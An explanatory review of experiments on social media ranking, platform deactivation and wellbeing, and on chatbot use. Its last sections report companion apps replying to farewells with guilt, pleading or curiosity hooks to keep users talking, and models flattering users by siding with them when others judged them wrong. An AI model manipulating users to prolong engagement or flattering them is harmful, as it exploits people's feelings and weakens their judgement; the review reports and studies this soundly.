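The figure for untrustworthy sources may overstate how much of their content Facebook's ordinary algorithm keeps out. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the trial, people with the usual feed were therefore seeing a version with stricter controls on misinformation than normal.

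On Bluesky, moral outrage and political content were about 37 percent more common in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one before the 2024 election, and nearly 80 percent more common after it. The users were active partisans on a left-leaning service, so they may have been unusually tolerant of political content. Even so, the engagement-ranked feed did not make them enjoy the platform more. Users given the researchers' redesigned feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, enjoyed the platform more after the election.

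### Do users seek this content themselves?

Feeds may be full of partisan and angry posts because people want them. David Lazer, who worked on all four of the first papers from the Meta project, told Fortune that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do". A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), supports this. In a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed participants less content from politically like-minded sources. After three months, polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims had not measurably changed.

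YouTube is the best-known case in this dispute. Critics argued that its recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step down "rabbit holes" into extremist videos. Milli and colleagues recount later studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. One of them, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), describes these viewers as already resentful. This evidence suggests that much of the audience for extreme channels had sought them out. Gauthier and colleagues also note that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little sign of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm surrounds people with views like their own.

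A subscription shows only that someone once decided to subscribe, and a recommendation may have prompted the decision. This happened in the X experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account seven weeks later, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. The new follows also changed what the switched group would see in the chronological feed, where posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common than for people who had never switched.

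Gauthier and colleagues explain why turning the algorithm on changed political views and turning it off did not by noting that people who leave the algorithmic feed keep following the accounts they found through it, so they still see much of the persuasive content. This would also fit the lack of any effect on attitudes in the Meta trial, where participants had used ranked feeds for years. The explanation isn't proven, because the people who had chosen X's chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. But chance is unlikely to explain the different results, because the group who turned the algorithm off was three times as large, and the estimated effect on their views was close to zero with a narrow margin of error.

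The Twitter audit bears on this dispute too, because it compared the algorithm's choices with users' wishes about individual posts as well as with the accounts they followed. Users' wishes explain the one-sidedness of the feed fairly well, since people removed their opponents' posts when given the choice. They also kept about as many attacks on the other side as engagement ranking had shown them, so not all the hostility in a feed is imposed on unwilling readers. Their wishes do not explain the overall level of anger, which fell when the researchers ranked posts by what people said they wanted.

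### How large and how general is the gap?

For most posts on Twitter in 2023, there was little conflict between what the algorithm showed and what people said they wanted. The clear gap was in political posts, and it was modest. If the gap is confined to politics, it affects much more of what people see on X than on Instagram. About half the posts in the algorithmic X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political. In the Meta trial, political content made up 13.5 percent of Facebook feeds and 5.3 percent of Instagram feeds.

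It is uncertain whether the gap between what feeds show people and what they say they want is confined to politics. The evidence comes almost entirely from the United States and from feeds of mostly written posts, and much of it comes from election campaigns. Researchers have not published a comparable audit of TikTok or of short videos on YouTube and Instagram, where the feed learns mainly from how long people watch. Clickbait, celebrity gossip and dieting videos may or may not produce a similar gap.

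Asking about posts one at a time also misses a kind of regret that the two-selves model predicts. Someone who watches 120 short videos in a day could truthfully say yes to each one and still wish they had stopped after 40.

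## Does social media harm wellbeing, and is the ranking to blame?

Someone can regret an evening of short videos without being less happy at the end of the month. To find out whether social media affects wellbeing over weeks or years, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. The most direct way to do this is a deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a platform for a time.

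### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest deactivation experiment took place before the American presidential election of 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment tested the effect of five additional weeks off. Afterwards, they asked participants how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one index.

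Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain. It would pass the usual statistical test on its own, but the wider project examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, and a few of those would be expected to pass by chance. After the researchers adjusted for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

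On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the people paid to stay off the platform used it anyway. The two estimates adjust for this, so they measure the effect of complete abstinence on people who left because they were paid.

The effect for Facebook was larger among people over 35. The effect for Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, and less than half that size in every other group. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings.

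People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Among the quarter or so of participants whose phones the researchers could track, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps together. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total didn't detectably fall. The trial therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and provides little evidence about replacing them with time spent with friends. If the other apps do similar harm, the estimates understate the effect of social media as a whole.

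Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the experiment, and they were all willing to leave for $25 a week. Someone who relies on Facebook to keep in touch with family abroad would probably have asked for more and so be missing from the data. Participants also knew what they had given up, which may have affected their answers. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but independent academics, whom Meta did not pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text.

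*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reported an earlier trial by two of the lead researchers. It covered about 1,600 people who would accept $102 to leave Facebook for a month before a midterm election. The improvement was larger than 0.060 SD and was greatest among people who had felt worse to begin with, though this pattern was not clear in the bigger trial. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The experiments' estimates range from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with an average of 0.11 when weighted by precision. The 0.47 estimate came from a one-week trial with 140 people and has a very wide margin of error. Estimates from small trials vary widely, and journals may be more willing to publish the striking ones, so the large trial's lower figures deserve more weight.

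### How much is 0.06 of a standard deviation?

The effect on one person is very small. Someone who was happier than half of users would become happier than about 52 percent of them. On the happiness question alone, leaving Facebook raised the average by 0.053 points on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to five people in a hundred going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" while the rest stayed the same. Psychological programmes such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, according to a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark. Leaving Facebook had about 22 percent of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15 percent.

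A shift of this size can still matter across a population. Suppose the unhappiest 10 percent of users score below some threshold. If scores follow a bell curve and everybody's rises by 0.06 SD, 9 percent will remain below it. In a country with 100 million users, that is a million fewer people in serious unhappiness, although hardly any of them would notice the change among the ordinary ups and downs of a month.

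This calculation assumes that everyone gains equally. The average would also be 0.06 SD if one user in ten gained 0.6 SD and the other nine gained nothing. Leaving would then be excellent advice for only a tenth of users, and the average doesn't show who they are.

Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram for five weeks improved mood in this age group by about 17 percent of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn that this does not mean Instagram caused 17 percent of the increase, since the effect of one person leaving for five weeks may differ from the effect of a whole generation joining over fifteen years.

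### Blocking the internet on phones

A more drastic experiment produced larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to install an app that cut off all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and people could go online on a computer. About half started at once, and the others served as a comparison group for two weeks before doing the same.

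Average phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. On a seven-point index of wellbeing, which combined life satisfaction with good and bad feelings, the group rose from 4.65 to 5.05, while the group still waiting rose from 4.45 to 4.54. The net gain was 0.31 points, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. For mental health, it was 0.60 points, roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers' own figures, 0.46 and 0.57, are higher because the researchers divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes instead of the standard deviation between people, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.060 from the Facebook trial.

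The paper reports that the improvement in depression was larger than the effect of antidepressants, but cautions that the samples and treatments are very different. Patients in drug trials usually can't tell whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, whereas everyone in this study knew whether their phone was blocked, and most could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Scores on an attention test that doesn't rely on self-report also improved, though by less, which suggests that wishful answers don't fully explain the results.

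Another headline figure, that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of three measures, is less impressive than it sounds because many people improved without treatment. In the group still waiting, 47 percent improved on wellbeing, 52 percent on mental health and 46 percent on attention. If those changes were independent, 86 percent of that group would have improved on at least one measure. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people whose mental health improves tend to report better wellbeing too.

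The experiment is better evidence about people who already want to cut their phone use than about people in general. About 83 percent of participants were clearly motivated to cut down. Even so, only 57 percent set up the block, and about a quarter of the original group kept it running on at least ten of the fourteen days. The main results include people who didn't comply, but exclude anyone who didn't answer all three surveys. Those who answered all three had better mental health at the start than those who dropped out.

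It also isn't clear which part of the phone was responsible, because the block removed social media along with work email, news, games, shopping and maps. Participants reported spending more time with other people, outdoors and exercising, and sleeping a little more, and statistically these changes account for part of the gain in wellbeing. In the Facebook and Instagram trial, by contrast, most of the freed time went to other apps. Total abstinence may not be necessary. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier* describes a German trial in which people who used their phones an hour less each day for a week had stronger and more stable benefits four months later than people who had given them up altogether.

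### When Facebook came to college

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied what happens when a platform reaches a whole community, rather than when one student leaves Facebook while her friends stay on it. They looked at the company's first two years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other American colleges a few at a time, admitting only people with a college email address. The researchers reconstructed the opening dates for 775 colleges, many from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them with more than 430,000 answers to a national survey of student health.

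Their method compares the change in depression rates at colleges that got Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. Suppose that Facebook arrives at one college between two surveys, and the share of students with depression there rises from 25 to 29 percent. At a college still without Facebook, the share rises from 22 to 24 percent. The method assumes that the first college would also have seen a two-point rise without Facebook, so it attributes the other two points to Facebook. Comparing changes removes the effect of permanent differences between colleges and of anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession.

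Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD. The researchers equate this to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, or to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent. The effect grew with time since Facebook's arrival, over the two and a half years the data cover. It was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk, and more of those students received diagnoses and took antidepressants.

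The design would mislead if students' mental health was already worsening faster at the colleges that got Facebook first. Those colleges were more selective, and their students had worse mental health beforehand. But Braghieri and colleagues looked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived, tried several other estimators, and compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, and the result held. The students also didn't know their answers would be used to judge Facebook, so a wish to please the researchers can't have influenced them.

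Unfavourable comparison with other people seems to be the main reason for the harm. Students who lived off campus, had less money or belonged to no fraternity or sorority had the most reason to feel left out, and they suffered more. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

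*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticises much research on this subject for "hopeless confounding" and identifies the college study as one of the few whose design could support causal claims. It also notes that "social media" in that study means a very early version of Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues estimate, under assumptions they call relatively strong, that Facebook explains about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades. That estimate extrapolates from the Facebook of 2005 to a period in which the product changed greatly.

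### Correlations and the argument about teenagers

Most research on social media and wellbeing is correlational. A 2022 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, cited by Allcott and colleagues, covered 226 such studies. Correlations alone don't establish whether heavy social media use makes people unhappy, unhappiness leads people to use it more, or something else causes both. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of a break-up, which makes people unhappy and leaves them more free time to spend on social media.

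Pooling hundreds of such studies makes the average correlation more precise but doesn't remove this problem. Allcott and colleagues tested how serious it is by applying the standard methods to their own participants. Neither comparing heavy and light users, with adjustments for background, nor following the same people over time reproduced the experimental result. The errors were unpredictable in direction, and some estimates had the wrong sign, so we can't correct the correlational literature by assuming that it always exaggerates.

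According to *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier*, researchers who disagree about this literature often find correlations of similar size but interpret them differently. Suppose the correlation between use and wellbeing is −0.1. One researcher squares it and reports that use accounts for 1 percent of the variation in wellbeing between people, which sounds negligible. Another reports that people whose use is one SD above average score 0.1 SD lower on wellbeing, and multiplies that by tens of millions of users. Both reports are based on the same correlation, which doesn't show that use causes lower wellbeing.

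The dispute is sharpest over adolescents. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, titled a 2023 essay "Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic in Teen Girls". The psychologist Candice Odgers questioned in *Nature* in 2024 whether social media was behind such an epidemic. The timing supports Haidt's side, at least superficially. The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, as social media spread. But many other things changed in that decade, and one national trend can't isolate the effect of social media.

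The experiments don't settle whether social media harms younger teenagers, because the big deactivation trial recruited only adults and the college study covered undergraduates. The Instagram result for women aged 18 to 24 makes harm to younger girls more plausible, but it can't tell us how large that harm would be, since a 14-year-old may be more vulnerable than a 22-year-old or may use the app differently.

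Social media may harm groups in ways that one person can't undo by quitting. If teenagers see less of each other because they are all at home on their phones, a girl who deletes Instagram while her friends keep it won't see them any more often. A trial that paid her to leave might show almost no benefit even if the platform had done great damage. This is a good reason not to treat 0.041 SD as an upper limit on the harm. Harm to groups is also difficult to test for, because researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns to go without the platform, or find another roll-out as convenient to study as Facebook's.

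Companies' own research has also contributed to the debate. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents under the headline "Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show". Internal documents are good evidence of what a company's staff believed or had warned about, which matters when judging responsibility. Whether the staff's conclusions were sound depends on how they did the research. A survey in which teenagers say an app makes them feel worse is useful, but it has the same weakness as any study without a comparison group.

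### Habit, self-control and the word "addiction"

People often call social media addictive, and Utah sued TikTok in 2023 over what it described as addiction harm to children. Economists use the term in a narrower, testable sense. They ask whether using a product now increases later use, and whether people use it more than they want to. *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, examined both questions using randomised bonuses for using less and limits that people could set for themselves. Braghieri and colleagues cite it as evidence that digital addiction exists.

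Researchers can test whether scrolling is habit-forming by paying people to cut back and measuring their use after the payments stop. For example, they could pay a random half of a group to cut their daily scrolling from 120 minutes to 60 for three weeks. If use returns to 120 minutes the day after the payments stop, people were responding only to the money. If it settles at 100, the weeks of lower use have weakened the desire to scroll. Announcing the bonus in advance also tests whether people understand their own habit, because those who do have a reason to start cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier.

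Self-set limits can be evidence of a different problem, which is that people scroll more than they want to. Someone who scrolls exactly as much as they want has no use for a tool that locks them out after an hour. If people adopt one without being paid to, and keep to limits below their normal use, they are trying to restrain their own future behaviour. In the two-selves model, the reflective self is restraining the impulsive self. Researchers can offer the tool to a random half of the group and measure how much it reduces use, which gives a rough estimate of how much of that use people would rather do without. The estimate will be too low if people can override the limit, or if they overestimate their willpower and never set one.

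The results of the phone-blocking trial hint at both problems, although its researchers designed it for another purpose. Two weeks after their block ended, participants in the first group were using their phones for 265 minutes a day, compared with 314 at the start. A weaker habit would explain the drop, but so would a new determination to cut down. Most people who wanted to use their phones less and had promised to keep the block on did not keep it on. Some of them may have lacked self-control, while others must have found that they needed their phones for practical tasks, such as checking a map.

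None of this amounts to addiction in the medical sense, which involves serious impairment as well as a strong habit. A person can scroll for twenty minutes longer than intended every night and still hold down a job, sleep adequately and see friends. Calling this an addiction makes a common lapse sound like an illness, and may make severe cases harder to identify. But a product can take up a lot of time that people would rather have spent on something else, even if it makes none of them ill.

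A more basic objection comes from research, reported in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026), that explains continued use without addiction. People stay because being off the network is worse than being on it, even if they would prefer that it did not exist.

### Paying for everybody to quit

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea on more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else kept using it. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a selected student would get it only if it at least matched the amount they had named. This gave students a reason to answer truthfully. If a student would leave for $50, asking for $70 could make them miss an offer of $60, and asking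 for $30 could mean they had to leave for $40.

The students then answered the same question on the understanding that the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to leave. Lastly, they said whether they would want money or give up money to have all the participants' accounts, including their own, deactivated together. The researchers said they would do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students.

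| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To leave when other participants are also asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For all participants to leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The usual way to value a product is to ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up. By that measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user. This compares having TikTok with being the only person without it. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using the app and $79 worse off as the only one without it. For Instagram, the corresponding losses are $6 and $53.

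These figures are averages, and students were divided. About 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave the app, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. Students who didn't use the apps were more willing to pay, and 83 percent of non-users would pay for a campus without TikTok. In the same exercise with map apps, which nobody uses for fear of being left out, students placed a large positive value on the apps even when everyone would lose them together.

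The amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only about half of the students who started the survey chose to take part in the deactivation study. In the Instagram version, participants thought there was about a 45 percent chance that the mass deactivation would happen, so some may not have answered very seriously, although those who thought it more likely were more eager for the deactivation. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, also reports whether students would prefer to live in a world without the app. Among TikTok users, 33 percent said yes, while 60 percent would pay for a month without it on campus. Some people may want a month's break without wanting TikTok to disappear for good. Among Instagram users, 57 percent preferred a world without the app.

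Users who wanted an app gone most often said they used it for fear of missing out. This was the main reason for 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok. It gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows texts from Android phones in green instead of blue, so that everyone in a group chat can see who doesn't own an iPhone.

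The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to deactivate their accounts felt slightly better, though they should have felt worse if leaving by themselves really made people less happy by an amount worth $55. In the phone-blocking trial, the people who most feared missing out improved the most. Perhaps people overestimate how bad it will be to miss things, a possibility that Bursztyn and colleagues leave open. Or the loss may be real but not something that questions about mood measure, such as not hearing about a party.

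If users are trapped, they need to act together. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers on the phone-blocking trial, suggested to McCombs School of Business that workplaces could vote on whether to adopt a block. But users who leave together could also move to other social apps. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people valued other social apps more when they imagined TikTok banned for everyone than when they imagined leaving it by themselves. In an experiment where groups of peers cut their TikTok and Instagram time together, they spent more of the freed time on other social apps than participants in earlier trials who cut back individually.

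### Is the ranking to blame?

Nearly all these studies test whether people are better off without a platform, so they can't isolate the effect of ranking. Deactivating an account removes the engagement-ranked feed, but also friends' posts, adverts, notifications and the ability to post. If leaving a platform improves mood by 0.06 SD, ranking might be lowering mood by 0.10 SD while contact with friends raises it by 0.04 SD. The same platform with a harmless feed would then be good for people. But a deactivation experiment would produce the same result if ranking had no effect and seeing other people's lives did all the harm, in which case changing the feed's ranking would achieve nothing.

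The college study shows that a platform without engagement ranking can still harm people. As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed when it spread across the colleges. Students visited one another's pages and compared themselves unfavourably with what they found. A modern feed could worsen this by selecting the most enviable pictures from everyone the user knows, or reduce it by showing comedy and cooking videos instead of acquaintances' posts. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

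Ranking could also do harm by taking up time, since people in the Meta feed trial spent less time on the platforms once their feeds became chronological. It is less clear whether the extra time itself is harmful. The phone-blocking trial suggests that it is, since people did better when they spent more time offline. But people who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, so their small improvement, if real, came from using their phones differently. Leaving also didn't help heavy users significantly more than light users, though we would expect it to if every extra hour did the same damage.

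Facebook and Instagram both ranked their feeds by predicted engagement, yet in the deactivation trial, leaving Facebook seemed to help older people most, while leaving Instagram seemed to help young women most. If that pattern holds up, ranking alone can't explain the harm, which must also depend on the content being ranked and who sees it.

Experiments that change the feed while keeping people on the platform are the right way to test whether ranking is to blame, but they have not measured wellbeing itself. The closest result so far is probably that Bluesky users reported enjoying the platform more with a redesigned feed after the 2024 election. People can enjoy a platform more without becoming less anxious or more satisfied with their lives.

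There is a little evidence on design features other than ranking. Castelo and colleagues cite field experiments in which people reported better concentration when they had fewer phone notifications, or received them in batches instead of throughout the day. Those experiments concern attention more than happiness, and cover notifications from every kind of app. The effect of autoplay and infinite scroll on how people feel weeks later is unknown.

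## What do experiments show about chatbots and wellbeing?

Researchers studying chatbots have mostly paid people to start using them, whereas in social media experiments they pay users to stop. A typical chatbot trial assigns volunteers to talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, varies a feature of the chatbot or the conversation, and measures loneliness and mood a few weeks later. This gives clean comparisons, but many of the volunteers would never have chosen to confide in a chatbot every day, so the results may not apply to people who do.

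### Does daily use change how people feel?

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one such trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use ordinary text, a voice with a professional manner, or a voice prompted to be warmer and more expressive. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations (such as reflecting on what one is grateful for), non-personal ones (such as how historical events shaped technology), or conversations about anything they liked.

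By the end of the trial, participants on average felt slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People used the expressive voice most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the professional voice and 4.4 for text, and they did not end up worse off. At equal daily use, both voice groups were a little less lonely than the text group and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The gaps in loneliness were only 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, where starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. Adjusting for daily use also weakens the randomisation, because the voices themselves made people talk longer. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares unusually keen users of ChatGPT's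 text mode with ordinary users of the expressive voice.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days using the companion app Replika or, as a control, playing *New York Times* word games. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one week, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale), but this difference was gone by the last day.

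The result rules out only large effects. A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.45 SD. It would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the 0.06 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a British trial large enough to look for small effects. They varied how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was, a trait that covered humour, professed emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. They did this with a steering vector, which is a direction in the numbers that a language model uses internally to represent text. Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the trait in the model's replies, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers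 made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, running from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely sociable), with the ordinary model at 0.

In one experiment, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population, each used an assigned version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half talked about emotional and personal matters and half about British policy debates. For some participants, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

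After a month, people with the warmer versions had the same emotional health as people with the colder ones, with an estimated difference of 0.00 SD (±0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and connection with others, was 0.04 SD (±0.06). Memory made no difference either. These results are precise, but they compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they don't show how either compares with having no chatbot.

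The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health, which was 0.06 SD lower after a month of discussing emotions than after a month of discussing politics. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Emotional health was about the same in this group as in people who had discussed emotions for a month, but it was higher in people who had discussed politics for a month. This suggests that the people who discussed emotions missed a benefit more than they were harmed. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies.

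### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in some habits the wanting continues after the pleasure has faded. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

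In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and grew fonder of the cold ones. They never found the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful than the cold ones.

Wanting, by contrast, increased with the warm versions. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with these versions, and the gap grew during the month. People who had used a warm version were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined, and it did so faster with the warm versions.

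This is good evidence that first impressions overstate how much people will keep enjoying a warm chatbot. Developers commonly train models on reactions to single replies or short exchanges, when warmth is most appealing. The evidence about wanting the chatbot is weaker. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect regret at losing it rather than craving.

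The researchers also tested whether people would give up time for the chatbot. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44 percent did. Participants were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once. Overall, the warm versions did not attract significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

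The paper classes 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret by itself, because a quarter of people would land in this group by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as fall. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The evidence for this difference is moderate (one-sided p = 0.025).

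Liking and wanting both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and fell at +1, where the chatbot's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to +0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

People's behaviour after payments stop is a better test of whether they want to use a product than their stated intentions. Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept up their daily task, and 65 people in each group answered. In the Replika group, 14 (22 percent) had continued after the trial, and six were still using it at four weeks. In the word-game group, 40 (62 percent) had continued, and 26 were still playing.

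The games are a demanding comparison because they offer a new puzzle every day. Even so, most people who tried the companion chatbot for three weeks did not get hooked on it. The trial was too small to show whether one person in a hundred might.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. They did in about 12 percent of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23 percent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

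The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot and announce that it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently coded each reply for emotional manipulation. The categories included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt or needy, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint.

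PolyBuzz used such tactics in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The average across these five was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, never used them.

The audit doesn't explain why the apps behave as they do. A language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could produce a clinging farewell even if nobody at the company asked for one. Chai fits poorly with the view that engagement training explains the pattern, because it had the lowest rate of the five apps even though its researchers have openly trained for longer conversations.

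To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could end the conversation at any time with a prominent button. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

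| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

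All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold at most, from a very low base.

Curiosity explained the success of the most effective reply, which made people want to know what the "one more thing" was. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after the other replies, often to tell the chatbot off, but it didn't make them stay longer. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. This is weak evidence about causes, because the researchers randomised the replies and not the feelings. In a stronger test, a follow-up with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, while expected enjoyment of continuing stayed the same within the margin of error. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation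 and after fifteen.

This is the most direct evidence of a chatbot gaining engagement without giving users anything they valued more. The amounts are small, and an extra minute and a half is hardly harmful, though nobody measured wellbeing. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and an engagement log would count those messages as continued use. Many of these people were polite about it, as they might be with a person who wouldn't let them go.

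Pleading and physical restraint raised people's stated intention to quit (last column of the table), so a company that tracked retention might well remove them on its own. The curiosity hook kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company selecting for both session length and retention would have no reason to drop it.

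### Flattery, judgement and trust

Sycophancy can arise when developers train a model on people's approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects users. They first measured how common it was in 11 models. The models were shown 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and on average sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

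In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had supported them rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They rated the supportive replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The effects did not vary detectably with personality, age or experience with AI. Participants described the flattering chatbot as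 objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one.

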